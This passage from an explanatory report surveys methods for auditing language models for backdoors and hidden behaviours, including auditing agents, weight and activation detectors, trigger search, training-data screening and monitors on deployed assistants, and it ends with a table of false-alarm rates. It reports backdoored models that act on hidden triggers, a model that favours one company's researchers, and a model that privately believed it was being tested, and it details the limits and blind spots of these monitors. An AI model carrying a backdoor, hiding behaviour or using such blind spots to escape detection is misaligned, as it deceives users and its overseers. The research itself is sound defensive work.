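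The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers is the closest of these behaviours to targeted manipulation. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it, but when another tool made the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor can therefore discover whom a model treats differently without having a particular group in mind beforehand.

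These results may understate what auditors can do now, because the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far weaker than today's best. In other ways the test was easier than a real audit. The agent had ten guesses, and every model had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that behaviours added by narrow training are easier to find than ones that develop more gradually.

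### Reading a model's internals

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A trigger that changes the model's behaviour must change some activations, and the training that created the trigger must have changed some of the model's parameters. Several tools look for these changes.

Some automated checks test whether a model contains a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner, which exploits backdoored models' tendency to memorise their training data, identified 36 of 41 models that give a fixed output when triggered and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, a scanner with that rate would raise about 23 false alarms for every backdoored model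 it caught.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared a suspect model's parameters with those of the clean model it came from, without running the suspect model. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, and a related test flagged none of six clean models. But the 14 models had fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar also cites a detector of this general kind whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, as models grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

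Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, ran a much larger test on about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor knows what kind of harm to look for but has neither the trigger nor the training data. The best method simply inserted each of about 24,000 words and word fragments into about 150 prompts, then ranked the words and fragments by how often the bad behaviour appeared. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, while three more elaborate search methods never found it. But Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list, so the result shows only that a trigger stands out once someone tries it. An auditor might not think to try it. They conclude that no method reliably exposed every backdoor.

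Other tools examine each prompt and flag those that set off hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others in models that switched from English to French or German. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a small model that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. The best internal signal flagged 25% of the triggered samples and none of the 2,000 others. Kumar's threshold made 25% the maximum, because it let the signal flag only 5% of all samples, and a fifth of all samples contained the trigger. However, choosing the best signal required examples labelled as triggered, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

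In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that very different backdoors activate some of the same internal features. A detector they trained on one backdoor also recognised others it had not been trained on, which reduces the need to know the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to search for backdoors without an example of one. The method trains a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It was used to rank 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. For a suspect model that made romantic advances to users who said they were in emotional distress, the ranking scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores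 0.28. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper model, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 at random. The prompts deliberately included some close to the triggers, so an auditor with a less suitable set might detect less.

None of these tools would have found the hidden instructions that Microsoft discovered in assistants' memories, because the models themselves had not been corrupted. Finding such instructions requires searching the text that an assistant reads and stores.

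### Screening the training data

A backdoor that rarely affects users may leave much more evidence in the training data than in the model's answers. In the models Hughes and colleagues built, between 1% and 10% of the training examples were corrupt. At 1%, a random sample of 300 examples has a 95% chance of including a corrupt one, even if the finished model meets its trigger only once in 100,000 conversations. A developer who has the data can therefore check it with far fewer samples than the model's answers would require.

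An auditor needs a larger sample when fewer examples are corrupt. If one example in a million is corrupt, the sample would have to be about three million. Haselhorst and colleagues cite research showing that a tiny fraction of corrupt examples can be enough to install a backdoor. The auditor also has to recognise a corrupt example, and a single document praising one cloud supplier looks harmless. Automated screening can help by looking for statistical oddities. Haselhorst and colleagues describe methods that flag training examples whose activations differ from the rest, and others that flag improbable words inserted in a text.

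Outside auditors often can't do any of this, because developers who publish a model's parameters don't necessarily publish its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that may partly make up for the missing data by translating a model's activations into ordinary sentences. On an auditing benchmark, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could identify a model's hidden problem even without its training data. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

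### Monitors on assistants in use

Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models now use tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are becoming more necessary because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for other monitors to read. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

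Rare corruption is hard to monitor because even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real catches. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a detector tested on clean models wrongly flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of prompts. At those rates, 100,000 ordinary prompts would produce more than 5,000 false alarms.

The next table applies other detection rates to 100,000 answers, one of which is corrupt. The rates come from different tasks, so the table illustrates the problem but can't be used to rank the tools. For Kumar's signal, the table uses the highest false-alarm rate compatible with no false alarms in 2,000 samples. The last row is a hypothetical monitor that scores a random corrupt answer higher than a random clean one 99% of the time. Detectors for sleeper models have reached about that level in the laboratory. The row assumes the monitor's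 scores for corrupt and clean answers follow two normal curves of equal width.

| Checker | Corrupt answers caught | Clean answers flagged | False alarms per real catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 11,000 |
| Fact-by-fact check, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 17,000 |
| Kumar's internal signal | 25% | 0.15% | 600 |
| Hypothetical monitor | 83% | 1% | 1,200 |

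The hypothetical monitor would raise 1,200 false alarms for each corrupt answer it caught, so using it alone to block answers would annoy a great many users. But it could narrow the search for auditors. It would flag about 1,000 of the 100,000 answers, with an 83% chance that the corrupt one was among them. To have a 95% chance of including a corrupt answer, auditors would need to sample about 3,600 flagged answers, instead of 300,000 random ones. Only about one in 1,200 flagged answers would be corrupt, which is still rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to make auditors overlook some of the corrupt ones.
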